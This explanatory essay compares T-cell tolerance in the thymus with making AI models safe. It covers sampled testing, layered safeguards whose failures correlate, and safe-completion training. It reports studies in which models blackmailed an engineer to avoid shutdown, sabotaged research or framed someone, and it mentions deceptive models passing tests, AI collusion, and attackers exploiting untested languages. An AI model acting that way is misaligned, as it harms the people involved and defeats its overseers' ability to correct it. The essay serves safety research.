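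A second test used 21 proteins that other researchers had identified as targets of APS-1 patients' antibodies. Receptors whose chance of survival rose by more than 50% without AIRE could bind peptides from 19 of them. But together these receptors could bind more than 61,000 peptides, so they would have matched many proteins by chance. Randomly chosen sets of proteins did as well about 3% of the time. The tissue result is better evidence, although it too relies on a list of genes from mice.

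APS-1 also shows that which peptides are missing matters more than how many. In a healthy thymus, each T cell misses at least half of the self-peptides, and possibly 95% of them. Most of the body is still protected because different T cells miss different peptides, so many of the cells that could attack a given tissue die. Without AIRE, the thymus loses only 15% of its peptides, but all the T cells miss those same peptides, and several organs become diseased.

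### What the model assumes

The model treats each T cell's encounters as independent random draws, though real T cells may meet peptides in a more structured way. Meyer and colleagues inferred the peptides on a cell's surface from gene activity, and took the number displayed from laboratory cell lines because nobody has comprehensive measurements for the thymus. Some of their choices make the sample look larger. For example, they used the type of presenting cell with the most varied gene activity, and their highest estimate of how much of a presenting cell's surface a T cell scans, though the second choice made little difference.

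The weakest part may be the estimate of cross-reactivity, on which nearly all the protection depends. For the main analysis, Meyer and colleagues trained BATMAN on data from only ten receptors, each with its own target peptide. When BATMAN was tested on predicting whether a peptide would activate a receptor, it scored about 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The broad result held for three other MHC variants, but those tests used the same method, so they cannot rule out a shared error.

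The model deletes a share of self-reactive receptors close to the 37 to 75% estimated in some earlier, independent theoretical and experimental work. This makes the central claim plausible, but testing it directly would require measuring which peptides individual T cells meet.

### Tolerating self is different from recognising a virus

A repertoire also has to attack pathogens, and measuring its self-reactivity cannot show whether it will. *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?* (Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes tolerance, which is a weak response to self, from discrimination, which is a stronger response to foreign peptides than to self-peptides.

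Suppose 100 T cells can bind a certain self-peptide and another 100 can bind a viral one. If deletion leaves ten of each, tolerance is good, but the response doesn't discriminate between the two peptides. If it leaves 60 that bind the self-peptide and 95 that bind the viral one, tolerance is poor, but the viral peptide still provokes the stronger response.

The 91.6% figure measures tolerance, but Meyer and colleagues also have one result that looks like discrimination. In their model, deletion reduced the median number of receptor types that could bind each self-peptide from 1,632 to 107, while the number that could bind a random peptide hardly changed. But real pathogen peptides look much more like ours than random peptides do.

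Wortel and colleagues tested discrimination with a simulation that uses the same kind of matching as the 1994 negative selection algorithm, in which enough neighbouring symbols must agree. They began with languages, generating every possible six-character string as a detector and deleting any that shared three adjacent characters with any of 500 strings of English, about one page of *Moby-Dick*. They then tested the remaining detectors on new strings of English and of Xhosa, a South African language. The detectors reacted more to Xhosa, so deletion on a single page had generalised to English strings that weren't used for deletion.

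Deleting on a small sample worked only with a moderate amount of cross-reactivity. Deletion had no effect on English outside the sample if detectors had to match all six characters, and it often removed the whole repertoire if matching one character was enough. The languages also had to be different enough, and the simulation could not distinguish one English book from another.

Deletion on a random sample did much worse on peptides. Wortel and colleagues set the matching rule so that each receptor bound about one peptide in 55,000, reasonably close to an experimental estimate of one in 30,000. They deleted receptors that reacted to a random sample of human peptides, then tested the rest on eight pathogens, including HIV, Ebola and the malaria parasite. The surviving receptors reacted only slightly more to the pathogens' peptides than to human peptides outside the sample, even when the sample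 was large. Most HIV peptides had many close matches among human peptides and none among other HIV peptides. By this measure, human and pathogen peptides were harder to tell apart than modern and medieval English.

A random sample tends to include many similar peptides that delete the same T cells, and to miss isolated peptides that no other peptide can replace. Wortel and colleagues got substantially better discrimination with samples that avoided this duplication, or that simply favoured peptides with rare amino acids. The second method worked even when the "foreign" peptides were human ones they had set aside. Nobody has shown that the thymus chooses its peptides in this way, and Wortel and colleagues say the ideal experiment is not yet feasible.

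Unlike the simulation by Meyer and colleagues, theirs also ignores how abundant each peptide is and tests the entire repertoire on a single sample instead of letting each T cell draw its own. The disappointing result on viruses therefore does not refute the 2026 estimate of tolerance, but it does mean that good tolerance does not guarantee a useful defence.

Tiffeau-Mayer, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *How Different are Self and Nonself?*, go further and argue that there is almost no general difference to learn. They find that self-peptides and foreign peptides follow nearly identical statistical patterns. T cells can tell them apart only because the body contains a specific, finite set of peptides, which leaves gaps for T cells to target. In machine learning terms, the immune system memorises its examples, which is usually a fault because it prevents a program from handling new ones.

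*Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance* gives an evolutionary reason to expect this. If self-peptides followed a simple rule, pathogens would be under strong pressure to evolve peptides that followed it too. The difficulty of telling self from non-self has led some immunologists to question those terms. *Learning the principles of T cell antigen discernment* (2025) proposes replacing "self/non-self discrimination" with "ligand discernment", because T cell responses vary by degree and depend on context.

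Memorising self also conflicts with the generalising that makes deletion efficient. Tiffeau-Mayer and colleagues calculate that the immune system should be most sensitive to peptides that differ from self by only one or two amino acids, which would help to explain how it can attack mutated proteins in tumours. But because T cells are cross-reactive, deleting those that recognise one self-peptide also removes those that recognise similar self-peptides, along with some that could recognise similar foreign or mutated peptides. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this risk of overgeneralising, but their model does not settle how the immune system avoids it.

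### What a random sample of an AI model's behaviour would miss

The formula also applies to a simple way of making a language model safer, in which developers test the model on randomly chosen requests and train away each harmful response they find. Here *T* is the chance that one request produces a particular harmful response, and *k* is the number of requests tested. With 5,000 requests, developers would almost certainly find a response that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on each request, but they would have a 99.5% chance of missing a one-in-a-million response.

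Deleting on a small sample could still be worthwhile for ordinary use. If users' requests resemble the tests, developers are most likely to remove the harmful responses that users would see most often. But in a service that handles 100 million requests a day, a harmful response that occurs once in a million requests would still appear about 100 times a day, even if no one tried to elicit it.

An attacker's requests do not resemble the sample, so they do not meet the first condition for generalisation. In the example with ten receptors, deletion prevented 98% of the average damage but left the four rare receptors almost untouched. Someone who could choose a receptor could still use one of those four, just as an attacker can search for the rare harmful responses that survive testing.

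Training a language model against one harmful request may also suppress its responses to similar requests, and the suppression can spread to related material that developers never selected. This gives some protection and is the closest counterpart to cross-reactivity, but it helps least against a request unlike anything in the tests.

Developers have an advantage over the thymus because they can choose what to sample. The results from Wortel and colleagues suggest spending less effort on near-duplicates and more on unusual cases. Developers can also give extra weight to severe harms, so that rarely requested instructions for a nerve agent count for more than a common insult.

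APS-1 is a reason to look for gaps that all the tests share. If every test is in English and a harmful response appears only when someone writes in Zulu, then *T* is zero and the response survives however many of these tests developers run. Adding a few hundred requests in other languages could help more than adding another million in English.

Random sampling is better suited to finding safeguards that block harmless requests. People with ordinary questions rarely try to get blocked, so a sample of past questions can resemble future ones fairly well. Testing safeguards on such a sample should prevent most everyday over-refusal, though it would still leave some people blocked, mostly those with unusual but legitimate needs.

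## The view that deletion is partial and regulation must do the rest

Healthy people carry large numbers of T cells that can recognise their own tissues. Many immunologists conclude that the thymus only thins out self-reactive cells, and that peripheral tolerance has to restrain the rest throughout life. The AI counterpart is that training will never remove every harmful response, so developers also need other safeguards.

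### Counting self-reactive cells in healthy blood

In *Clonal Deletion Prunes, but does not Eliminate Self-Specific αβ CD8+ T Lymphocytes*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) used tetramers to search for self-specific T cells. A tetramer is a cluster of four MHC molecules that all hold the same peptide and carry a fluorescent label. T cells that fit the peptide bind the tetramer and light up, even if they no longer respond to anything. Older tests checked whether T cells multiplied, so they could miss the unresponsive ones.

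Yu and colleagues used four viral peptides that their donors had almost certainly never been exposed to, from HIV, hepatitis C, cytomegalovirus and H5N1 bird flu. Between one in 100,000 and one in a million of the donors' CD8 cells recognised each of these peptides. Cells that recognised four of the body's own peptides were about as common. The most common cells of all recognised preproinsulin, from which the body makes insulin, and made up as many as one in 10,000 CD8 cells in healthy donors. Five people with type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, had only 2.7 times as many of these CD8 cells as five people without it.

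These counts don't show how many cells deletion had removed. To estimate that, Yu and colleagues used the human equivalent of HY, the male peptide from the 1988 mouse experiment, which is self for men and foreign to women. An average of one CD8 cell in 200,000 recognised it in nine men, compared with one in 68,000 in seven women. They left out an eighth woman, who had recently given birth to a son and had far more of these cells. About a third of the cells had therefore escaped deletion in men, which leaves an average man with roughly a million of them.

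In the 1988 mice, almost all such cells died. Yu and colleagues suggest that those mice were unusual because their receptor came from a T cell that responded especially well to HY and because the added genes switched on too early. The timing is probably not the main reason, since a later mouse with corrected timing showed similar deletion. But after a strong stimulus revived the men's surviving cells in the laboratory, they killed male cells about as efficiently as the women's cells did, so they were not just weak binders.

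Other experiments give very different figures. *CD8+ T cell self-tolerance permits responsiveness but limits tissue damage* found only about 1.4 times as many T cells matching a self-peptide in mice that lacked the peptide as in normal mice. *Humanized Mice Reveal New Insights Into the Thymic Selection* reports "profound yet incomplete" deletion of T cells matching another peptide in mice with human immune cells. The 2026 review *To Be or Not to Be* still holds that the vast majority of self-reactive T cells die in the thymus.

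Much of the disagreement may come from how widely the thymus displays each peptide. *Tolerance is established in polyclonal CD4 T cells* tested this with mice that made the same foreign protein, green fluorescent protein, in different organs. When thymic cells displayed its peptides uniformly, the matching T cells were deleted. When display was limited, deletion was partial and more of the surviving cells were regulatory T cells. T cells ignored peptides that never appeared in the thymus.

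Legoux and colleagues (2015), in *CD4 T cell tolerance to tissue restricted self antigens*, found that deletion sometimes contributed nothing to tolerance of proteins confined to one organ. For proteins made in the lung and intestine, extra regulatory T cells from the thymus kept the mice tolerant. For a pancreatic protein, the mice had no tolerance under normal conditions, so a healthy pancreas does not prove that T cells tolerate its proteins.

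### Dying and surviving cells have similar receptors

If the thymus deleted every T cell with a dangerous receptor, the receptors of dying cells should differ clearly from those of survivors. Camaglia and colleagues looked for this difference in three genetically identical mice. They separated T cells by stage of development, using one marker for cells that had received a receptor signal and another for dying cells, then sequenced the receptors. They trained classifiers to predict a cell's group from its receptor sequence.

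The classifiers did poorly on single receptors but much better on groups. Given 30 receptors that all came from dying helper T cells or all from mature ones, a classifier told the two apart with a score above 0.85 (guessing would score 0.5). Similarly, a coin's slight bias is almost impossible to detect from one toss but can become clear over many. Deletion seems to make certain receptors less likely to survive without eliminating them.

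This is weaker evidence for incomplete deletion than the counts in blood. The marker for dying cells was imperfect and also picked up cells damaged during preparation. Cells with the strongest self-reactions may have died too quickly to appear in the sample. Camaglia and colleagues also had to analyse each receptor's two chains separately, although both help determine what it binds.

In *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance*, Thierry Mora and Aleksandra Walczak add the further caveat that each self-peptide may remove its own small patch of receptors, and thousands of scattered patches could be too hard for current methods to detect. The classifiers also struggled to separate helper from killer T cells, which certainly undergo different selection, so real selection can evidently leave only a faint trace in the sequences.

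### Regulatory T cells

Experiments on newborn mice strongly supported the idea that some T cells restrain others. Removing the thymus three days after birth caused autoimmune disease, which made little sense if the thymus only supplied T cells that attack. Shimon Sakaguchi found that T cells from healthy mice could prevent this disease, and in 1995 he identified the protective cells by two surface molecules, CD4 and CD25.

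Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell studied scurfy mice, a strain in which males die within weeks because T cells attack their organs. In 2001 they traced the disease to a gene they named *Foxp3* and linked mutations in the human version, *FOXP3*, to a severe autoimmune disease in boys. Two years later, Sakaguchi and other researchers showed that this gene controls the development of regulatory T cells. Brunkow, Ramsdell and Sakaguchi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in medicine for this work.

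When a strongly self-reactive CD4 cell becomes regulatory instead of dying, it switches on *FOXP3*, leaves the thymus and becomes active when it meets self-peptides in the body. It can then protect the body by taking up the interleukin-2 that nearby T cells need to multiply, or by making those cells unresponsive.

Regulatory T cells are only 5 to 10% of CD4 cells, and Mora and Walczak say it is still unclear whether so few can provide all the regulation needed. *Conserved developmental rewiring of the TCR signalosome drives tolerance in innate-like lymphocytes* reports that when researchers destroyed regulatory T cells in mice, ordinary killer T cells became active throughout the body. Yet a group of self-reactive T cells in the lining of the small intestine stayed quiet and the tissue remained healthy, so those self-reactive cells must have some other restraint.

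### Anergy

A T cell normally needs two signals before it attacks. Its receptor must bind a peptide, and the cell displaying the peptide must give a second signal, called co-stimulation. This second signal is strongest during infection or inflammation, so a self-reactive T cell in healthy tissue often gets only the receptor signal. It may then become anergic, meaning it stays alive but multiplies poorly if it meets the peptide again.

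To test for anergy, Yu and colleagues took equal numbers of self-specific and foreign-specific cells from each of five donors and gave both groups their matching peptides, along with an antibody that imitates co-stimulation. The foreign-specific cells multiplied, while the self-specific cells declined in number. The same thing happened in three more blood samples with a different set of peptides.

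A stronger stimulus did make the self-specific cells multiply, so anergy is reversible. Yu and colleagues suspect that this is useful, because a severe infection could activate the cells that also recognise the pathogen. Reversible anergy would also help explain why autoimmune disease sometimes follows an infection.

Active T cells can also be restrained. In *Functional Tolerance is Maintained Despite Proliferation of CD4 T Cells*, Ausubel, Chodos and colleagues (2002) gave mice T cells that recognised a protein made in the pancreas. The T cells responded to the protein, but the mice stayed healthy, even after a vaccination designed to provoke an attack. When the researchers also blocked CTLA-4, a molecule that restrains active T cells, the vaccinated mice rapidly developed diabetes. The healthy mice had therefore carried T cells capable of causing the disease, and CTLA-4 had kept those cells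 from doing so.

### A quorum of about 40 cells

Butler and colleagues proposed that T cells use quorum sensing, attacking only in sufficient numbers. If so, partial deletion could produce nearly complete tolerance. Active T cells release and detect signalling molecules such as interleukin-2, so each cell's response can depend on how many others are active nearby.

Mora and Walczak report that the best threshold in the model by Butler and colleagues is around 40 cells. After deletion, 10 to 30 T cells recognise a typical self-peptide and 50 to 100 recognise a typical foreign one, so a threshold of 40 falls between the two ranges.

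Suppose that 60 T cells initially recognise a self-peptide, another 60 recognise a viral one, and a group needs at least 40 cells to attack. If each self-reactive cell has a one-in-three chance of escaping deletion, as in the men's blood, about 20 will survive. The chance that 40 or more survive is less than one in a million if the cells' fates are independent. If deletion spares most of the cells that recognise the virus, more than 40 of them remain and can attack. The T cells can therefore respond to the virus and not to the self-peptide, even though the thymus wrongly spares or deletes many individual cells.

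Later experiments found that T cells do make some decisions collectively, and Camaglia and colleagues cite an estimate that a quorum takes at least 30 active cells. But the model's numbers come from mice. A man with a million T cells that recognize one male peptide is far above a threshold of 40, so a human quorum would have to depend on how many cells gather in one place.

Mora and Walczak object mainly that the model assumes each peptide starts with roughly the same number of T cells that recognise it. Before any deletion, that number can vary by a factor of 10 to 100. If 200 cells recognise a self-peptide and deletion removes half, 100 remain. A foreign peptide that started with 100 cells and lost none would also have 100, so a quorum threshold could not distinguish the two. Raising the threshold above 100 would protect the self-peptide, but the immune system would then fail to respond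 to many viruses.

A quorum therefore needs to be combined with a mechanism that responds to more than the number of cells. Mora and Walczak suggest that the immune system adapts to whatever stays constant. A self-peptide that is always present would stimulate both ordinary and regulatory T cells until the two balance. A new virus would upset this balance, and ordinary T cells could attack before the regulatory cells caught up. But this idea does not easily explain the response to cytomegalovirus, which can persist in the body for years while a large and growing share of T cells responds to it.

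### Why regulation cannot replace deletion

Even perfect quorum sensing depends on deletion, which can be partial but must leave the groups different in size. In the example with 60 cells for each peptide, both groups would be above the threshold without deletion in the thymus, and T cells would attack the body as readily as the virus.

Faults in the thymus can also cause disease while peripheral tolerance is still in place. The inherited disease APS-1 is one example, and mice can develop autoimmune disease in a single organ if just one of that organ's proteins is not displayed in the thymus.

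This evidence is hard to interpret because the thymus also uses the same peptides to produce regulatory T cells. *Altered selection on a single self ligand* describes a self-peptide that directed T cells to become regulatory without causing measurable deletion. When mice lost tolerance to that peptide, regulatory T cells for other peptides could not make up for the loss. Some of the damage in APS-1 may therefore come from missing regulation, although the patients' thymuses also delete fewer dangerous cells.

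The results from Legoux and colleagues give a clearer reason to keep deletion. Repeated exposure to a protein eventually broke the tolerance that regulatory T cells maintained, but not the tolerance based on deletion. Deletion kills T cells, so they cannot become active again and regulatory T cells don't have to keep suppressing them at every new provocation.

Neither deletion nor regulation is enough alone, since scurfy mice die even though their thymus can still delete T cells. In *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire*, Sodi, Cowley and colleagues (2026) consider regulatory T cells and quorum sensing the two main candidates for explaining why tolerance is so reliable when deletion is not. They add that the two could work together, and that nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

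### The case for layered alignment

Reis and La Cava draw on immunology to argue that AI developers should combine several different kinds of methods. They divide existing methods into behavioural ones, which judge a model by its inputs and outputs, and representational ones, which examine or change the activity inside it. Refusal training, a behavioural method, can fail on requests unlike those used in training, and a model that has learned to deceive may pass every behavioural test. Representational methods might expose the deception, but they can also fail on unfamiliar inputs and become much harder to apply as models grow.

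They propose that developers use both kinds together and let the results of one inform the other. Developers should assume that every method will eventually fail, keep checking models after release, and have ways to contain and repair failures. This resembles the immunologists' view that restraint must continue after T cells leave the thymus.

Reis and La Cava particularly want developers to check a model with different methods from those they used to train it. They compare reusing the same methods to inspecting a room that had insects under the same light used to clean it. The cleaner turns on the ceiling light, most of the insects run under the sofa, and the cleaner removes those still in view. A health inspector who relies on that light will then wrongly conclude that the room is clean.

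Refusal training resembles anergy more than deletion, because the model keeps the ability to give harmful answers and a well-designed prompt can elicit them. On this view, another safeguard should be ready when that happens.

The proposal as a whole is untested. Its best support comes from a few studies that combined methods, including an audit in which one team used both kinds of method to find an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Reis and La Cava also acknowledge that extra layers cost more to run, may give results that are hard to reconcile, and can produce more false alarms.

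A quorum, which requires several safeguards to agree before blocking a request, could reduce false alarms. Suppose three independent safeguards each flag 5% of harmless requests and miss 10% of harmful ones. If any one of them can block a request, the system blocks about 14% of harmless requests and lets through 0.1% of harmful ones. If two must agree, it blocks 0.7% of harmless requests but lets through 2.8% of harmful ones. The body can often recover from a slow response to an infection, but a developer may not be able to accept letting through 28 times as many harmful requests.

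### Layers that fail together

All of these figures assume that the safeguards fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much depends on this assumption. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

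Most real safeguards fall somewhere in between. If two safeguards each miss a share *p* of harmful requests, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then:

share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

When *p* is 10%, 1% of requests get past both safeguards if the correlation is zero, and 5.5% do if it is 0.5. At a correlation of 1, 10% get past both, the same as with one safeguard alone.

Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a model pretending to be aligned. Three techniques that fit easily into current training are learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. All three were vulnerable to the same five conditions, and the last two also shared a sixth, collusion between AI systems. The comparison, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, rests on argument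 rather than measurement, but it gives a good reason not to count these techniques as three separate layers of protection.

Measurements also give little support to the assumption that safeguards fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on two small, older models and could not show that the failures of any pair differed more than those from two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model.

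Using different developers or different models may not solve the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases. The paper also cites evidence that AI models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model judging other models favours those similar to itself.

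Deletion and regulation in the immune system also share weak points. A self-peptide that is missing from the thymus can neither trigger the deletion of T cells there nor turn them into regulatory T cells. *B7-CD28 co-stimulation modulates central tolerance via thymic clonal deletion and Treg generation* found that the same co-stimulation pathway influences both processes. A developer creates a similar weakness by using one list of harmful requests to train both a model's refusals and its classifier, because a kind of request that the list omits may get past both.

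To find out whether a new safeguard helps, developers need to test it on harmful requests that the existing ones miss, because its overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose an existing safeguard misses 10% of harmful requests. Adding another that also misses 10% leaves 5.5% unblocked if the two safeguards' misses have a correlation of 0.5. Adding one that misses 20%, but independently of the first, leaves only 2%. Dung and Mai therefore recommend often favouring techniques that fail in different ways, even if those techniques fail more often.

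## The view that good behaviour must be taught rather than left over

According to a third view, developers have to teach good behaviour directly, because what remains after they remove the bad responses will not reliably be good. Deletion and regulation both stop bad responses, but neither determines what a system does instead. A chatbot that refuses every request gives no harmful answers, and a person with no T cells has none that attack the body, but the chatbot is no help to its users and the person is vulnerable to infection.

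### Positive selection as a test of usefulness

The thymus selects for useful T cells as well as deleting self-reactive ones. Most of the T cells that die there fail positive selection, which tests whether they can bind the body's own peptides and MHC molecules at all. If the thymus only deleted self-reactive cells, it would also release the cells that fail this test, and by Yates's figures useless cells would outnumber useful ones by at least fifteen to one.

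The thymus cannot test a T cell on a virus that the body has not met, so it tests the cell on self-peptides instead. *The partitioning of TCR repertoires by thymic selection* explains that a receptor that can recognise self-peptides on the body's MHC molecules can probably also recognise some of the roughly 500 billion possible foreign peptides on the same molecules.

*Insights into Thymus Development and Viral Thymic Infections* describes how a T cell keeps rearranging the genes for one of the two chains in its receptor until the receptor interacts productively with an MHC molecule. This is the closest the thymus comes to teaching, but it is trial and error, because a failed attempt does not guide the next one. AI training adjusts a model's weights in a direction that improves its answers, so developers can teach in a fuller sense than the thymus can.

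Positive selection generally comes before deletion, though the two overlap. *Indispensable epigenetic control of thymic epithelial cell development and function* describes two waves of deletion. The first is in the cortex, the outer part of the thymus, where positive selection takes place, and the second is in the medulla, the inner part. In one model that Yates reviews, a cell is about ten times as likely to be deleted in the medulla as in the cortex.

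### The danger model

Positive selection happens before a T cell meets any threat. The danger model, which the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed in 1994, is about what makes the immune system attack later. In Burnet's theory, foreignness triggers the attack, yet the body tolerates a fetus and the bacteria in a healthy gut. *Living in a Hostile World* reports that in Matzinger's model, the immune system responds mainly to whatever causes damage and less to foreignness.

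In the danger model, an immune attack begins with an injured cell. If the cell bursts, its contents spill out and activate dendritic cells, which display peptides to T cells. The activated dendritic cells also provide the co-stimulation that a T cell needs before it attacks. A cell that dies by apoptosis normally stays sealed until other cells clear it away, so it doesn't activate dendritic cells. According to *Immune Tolerance Regulation Is Critical to Immune Homeostasis*, the model predicts that T cells become tolerant of a peptide they meet without danger signals.

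This differs from an earlier proposal by Charles Janeway, in which dendritic cells respond to molecular patterns that many microbes share. If a microbe has those patterns but does no damage, Janeway's theory predicts a response and Matzinger's predicts none. The predictions are reversed for injured tissue without microbes.

*The danger theory* (Pradeu and Cooper, 2012) reviews evidence that, in mice, burst cells activated resting dendritic cells but cells that had died by apoptosis did not. It also reports that injured cells release uric acid, and that removing the acid weakened killer T cells' response to a target on transplanted cells.

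Their main objection is that "danger" has no clear definition of its own. Pollen is harmless, but many people's immune systems attack it. A defender of the model can reply that the immune system mistakes pollen for a danger, but then "danger" just means whatever the immune system attacks, and the explanation is circular.

Pradeu and Cooper think the danger model becomes testable if "danger" means damage to cells or tissues, but some evidence counts against this version. Matzinger attributed the rejection of transplants to damage from surgery, yet the body accepts a graft of its own tissue after similar surgery. Some microbial molecules provoke a response without any damage. Immune attacks also cause damage, so if damage always triggered an attack, attacks would never end. Pradeu and Cooper accept that the body's own signals can start some immune responses, but doubt that damage explains them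 all.

The danger model also has a classification problem. *A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* points out that it must distinguish danger from non-danger, just as the older theory had to distinguish self from nonself. AI developers face the same problem if they judge a model by the harm its answers could do instead of by the kind of request it receives.

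### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this fails. o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, received two versions of a question about igniting a material used in fireworks, both asking for the same information. It gave detailed electrical specifications when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the question opened by asking how to light the material from a distance.

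OpenAI's alternative, which it used in GPT-5, is called safe-completion training. During reinforcement learning, one program scores each answer's safety from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose full instructions for igniting the material score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so their reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that withholds the specifications but directs the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training would favour the last answer, whereas a reward for refusing correctly might give it the same score as the bare refusal.

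Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer than the other when the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe when it was plainly benign or malicious. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also over a point more helpful on a four-point scale, mainly because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other model refused.

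An automated grader produced these results by applying OpenAI's content policy, which the company had recently changed to allow more general information about wrongdoing. Human reviewers who had not seen the policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

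The one regression was that the safe-completion model gave unsafe answers slightly more often when users with clearly malicious intent asked for help with illicit activity. A model trained to offer something useful has more opportunities to reveal too much. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

The method also depends on how OpenAI defines harm, much as the danger model depends on a definition of danger. An injured cell releases its contents after the damage has happened, but a safety score has to predict from the text alone what someone might do with it.

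### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

An agent can also do harm that nobody requested. In earlier tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic found that Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause and compared ways to train the behaviour away.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the safety training had left a gap, because nearly all of it consisted of conversations, with no examples of a model using tools to act. In an unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. If they are right, the behaviour left over in situations that safety training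 doesn't cover comes from text that nobody chose as a guide to conduct.

They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table gives the average of the three. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Training material | Amount | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
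| Scenarios like the tests, with the AI acting well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice was the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. It still matched the best result from the test-like scenarios, using about 1/28 as much text. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the model made harmful choices 19% of the time.

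The advice also improved results in a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios improved the test scores but not the audit results. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never chose blackmail in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. This kind of training can therefore make a model look safer without making it much safer, which makes the tests less useful as a warning to developers.

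In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took a model that had completed only pretraining and trained it on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well, then briefly on ordinary conversations. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

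In these experiments, explanations of good behaviour carried over better than examples of it. The experiments do not compare teaching with pure deletion, because even the scenarios that reduced harmful choices only to 15% showed an AI behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues do not know what made the stories work, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

### Learning from toxic text

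Teaching good behaviour may also require some knowledge of bad behaviour. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on more toxic text, such as insults and slurs, becomes easier to correct afterwards.

Their reasoning starts with how models represent concepts. A model can represent a concept as a direction in its internal activity, but it has more concepts than it has room for, so the directions overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with those for other concepts, pushing the model away from toxicity will disturb them too. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other concept:

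entanglement of concept *i* = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept *j*

Here *v* is a vector of length one in a concept's direction. An entanglement of 0 means the concept overlaps with no other, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. In a tiny artificial model, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and their entanglement fell as Li and colleagues added examples.

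They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum with many abusive posts. They corrected the models with steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table compares the model trained only on clean text with one whose training data was 10% 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and a higher prediction error means steering did more damage to the model's general use of language.

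| Model | Steering | Toxicity (Toxigen) | Toxicity (Real Toxicity Prompts) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean text only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean text only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with medium steering, and its language degraded less. Strong steering reduced its toxicity further but degraded its language much more. The benefit from steering peaked at about 10% 4chan data and shrank with larger amounts.

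The advantage also depended on the training method. After training that rewarded preferred answers over rejected ones, the model with 10% 4chan data scored 27.5 on Toxigen, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. After training on example answers alone, the scores were nearly the same, at 37.6 and 39.3.

Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack designed to elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. The difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance.

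The result may not extend to dangerous knowledge. A model has to recognise an insult to avoid writing one, so examples can help, but training it on more recipes for nerve agents would also teach it how to make the agents. Li and colleagues studied only toxicity and left other kinds of harmful text to future work.

### An argument from immunity against suppression

The 2026 LessWrong essay that described suppressed behaviour as part of a model's general reasoning capacity also proposes a remedy. It suggests training models on first-person accounts of a mind that feels drawn to a harmful line of thought, such as resisting shutdown to finish a task, and recognises it as a trap. If a model learned the harmful pattern and how to recognise it together, a prompt that activated one should also activate the other.

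This claim is testable. The author predicts that such a model would be harder to trick into harmful behaviour, and that researchers would find both patterns active inside it when someone tried to trick it. The author has not run these experiments and invites others to run them.

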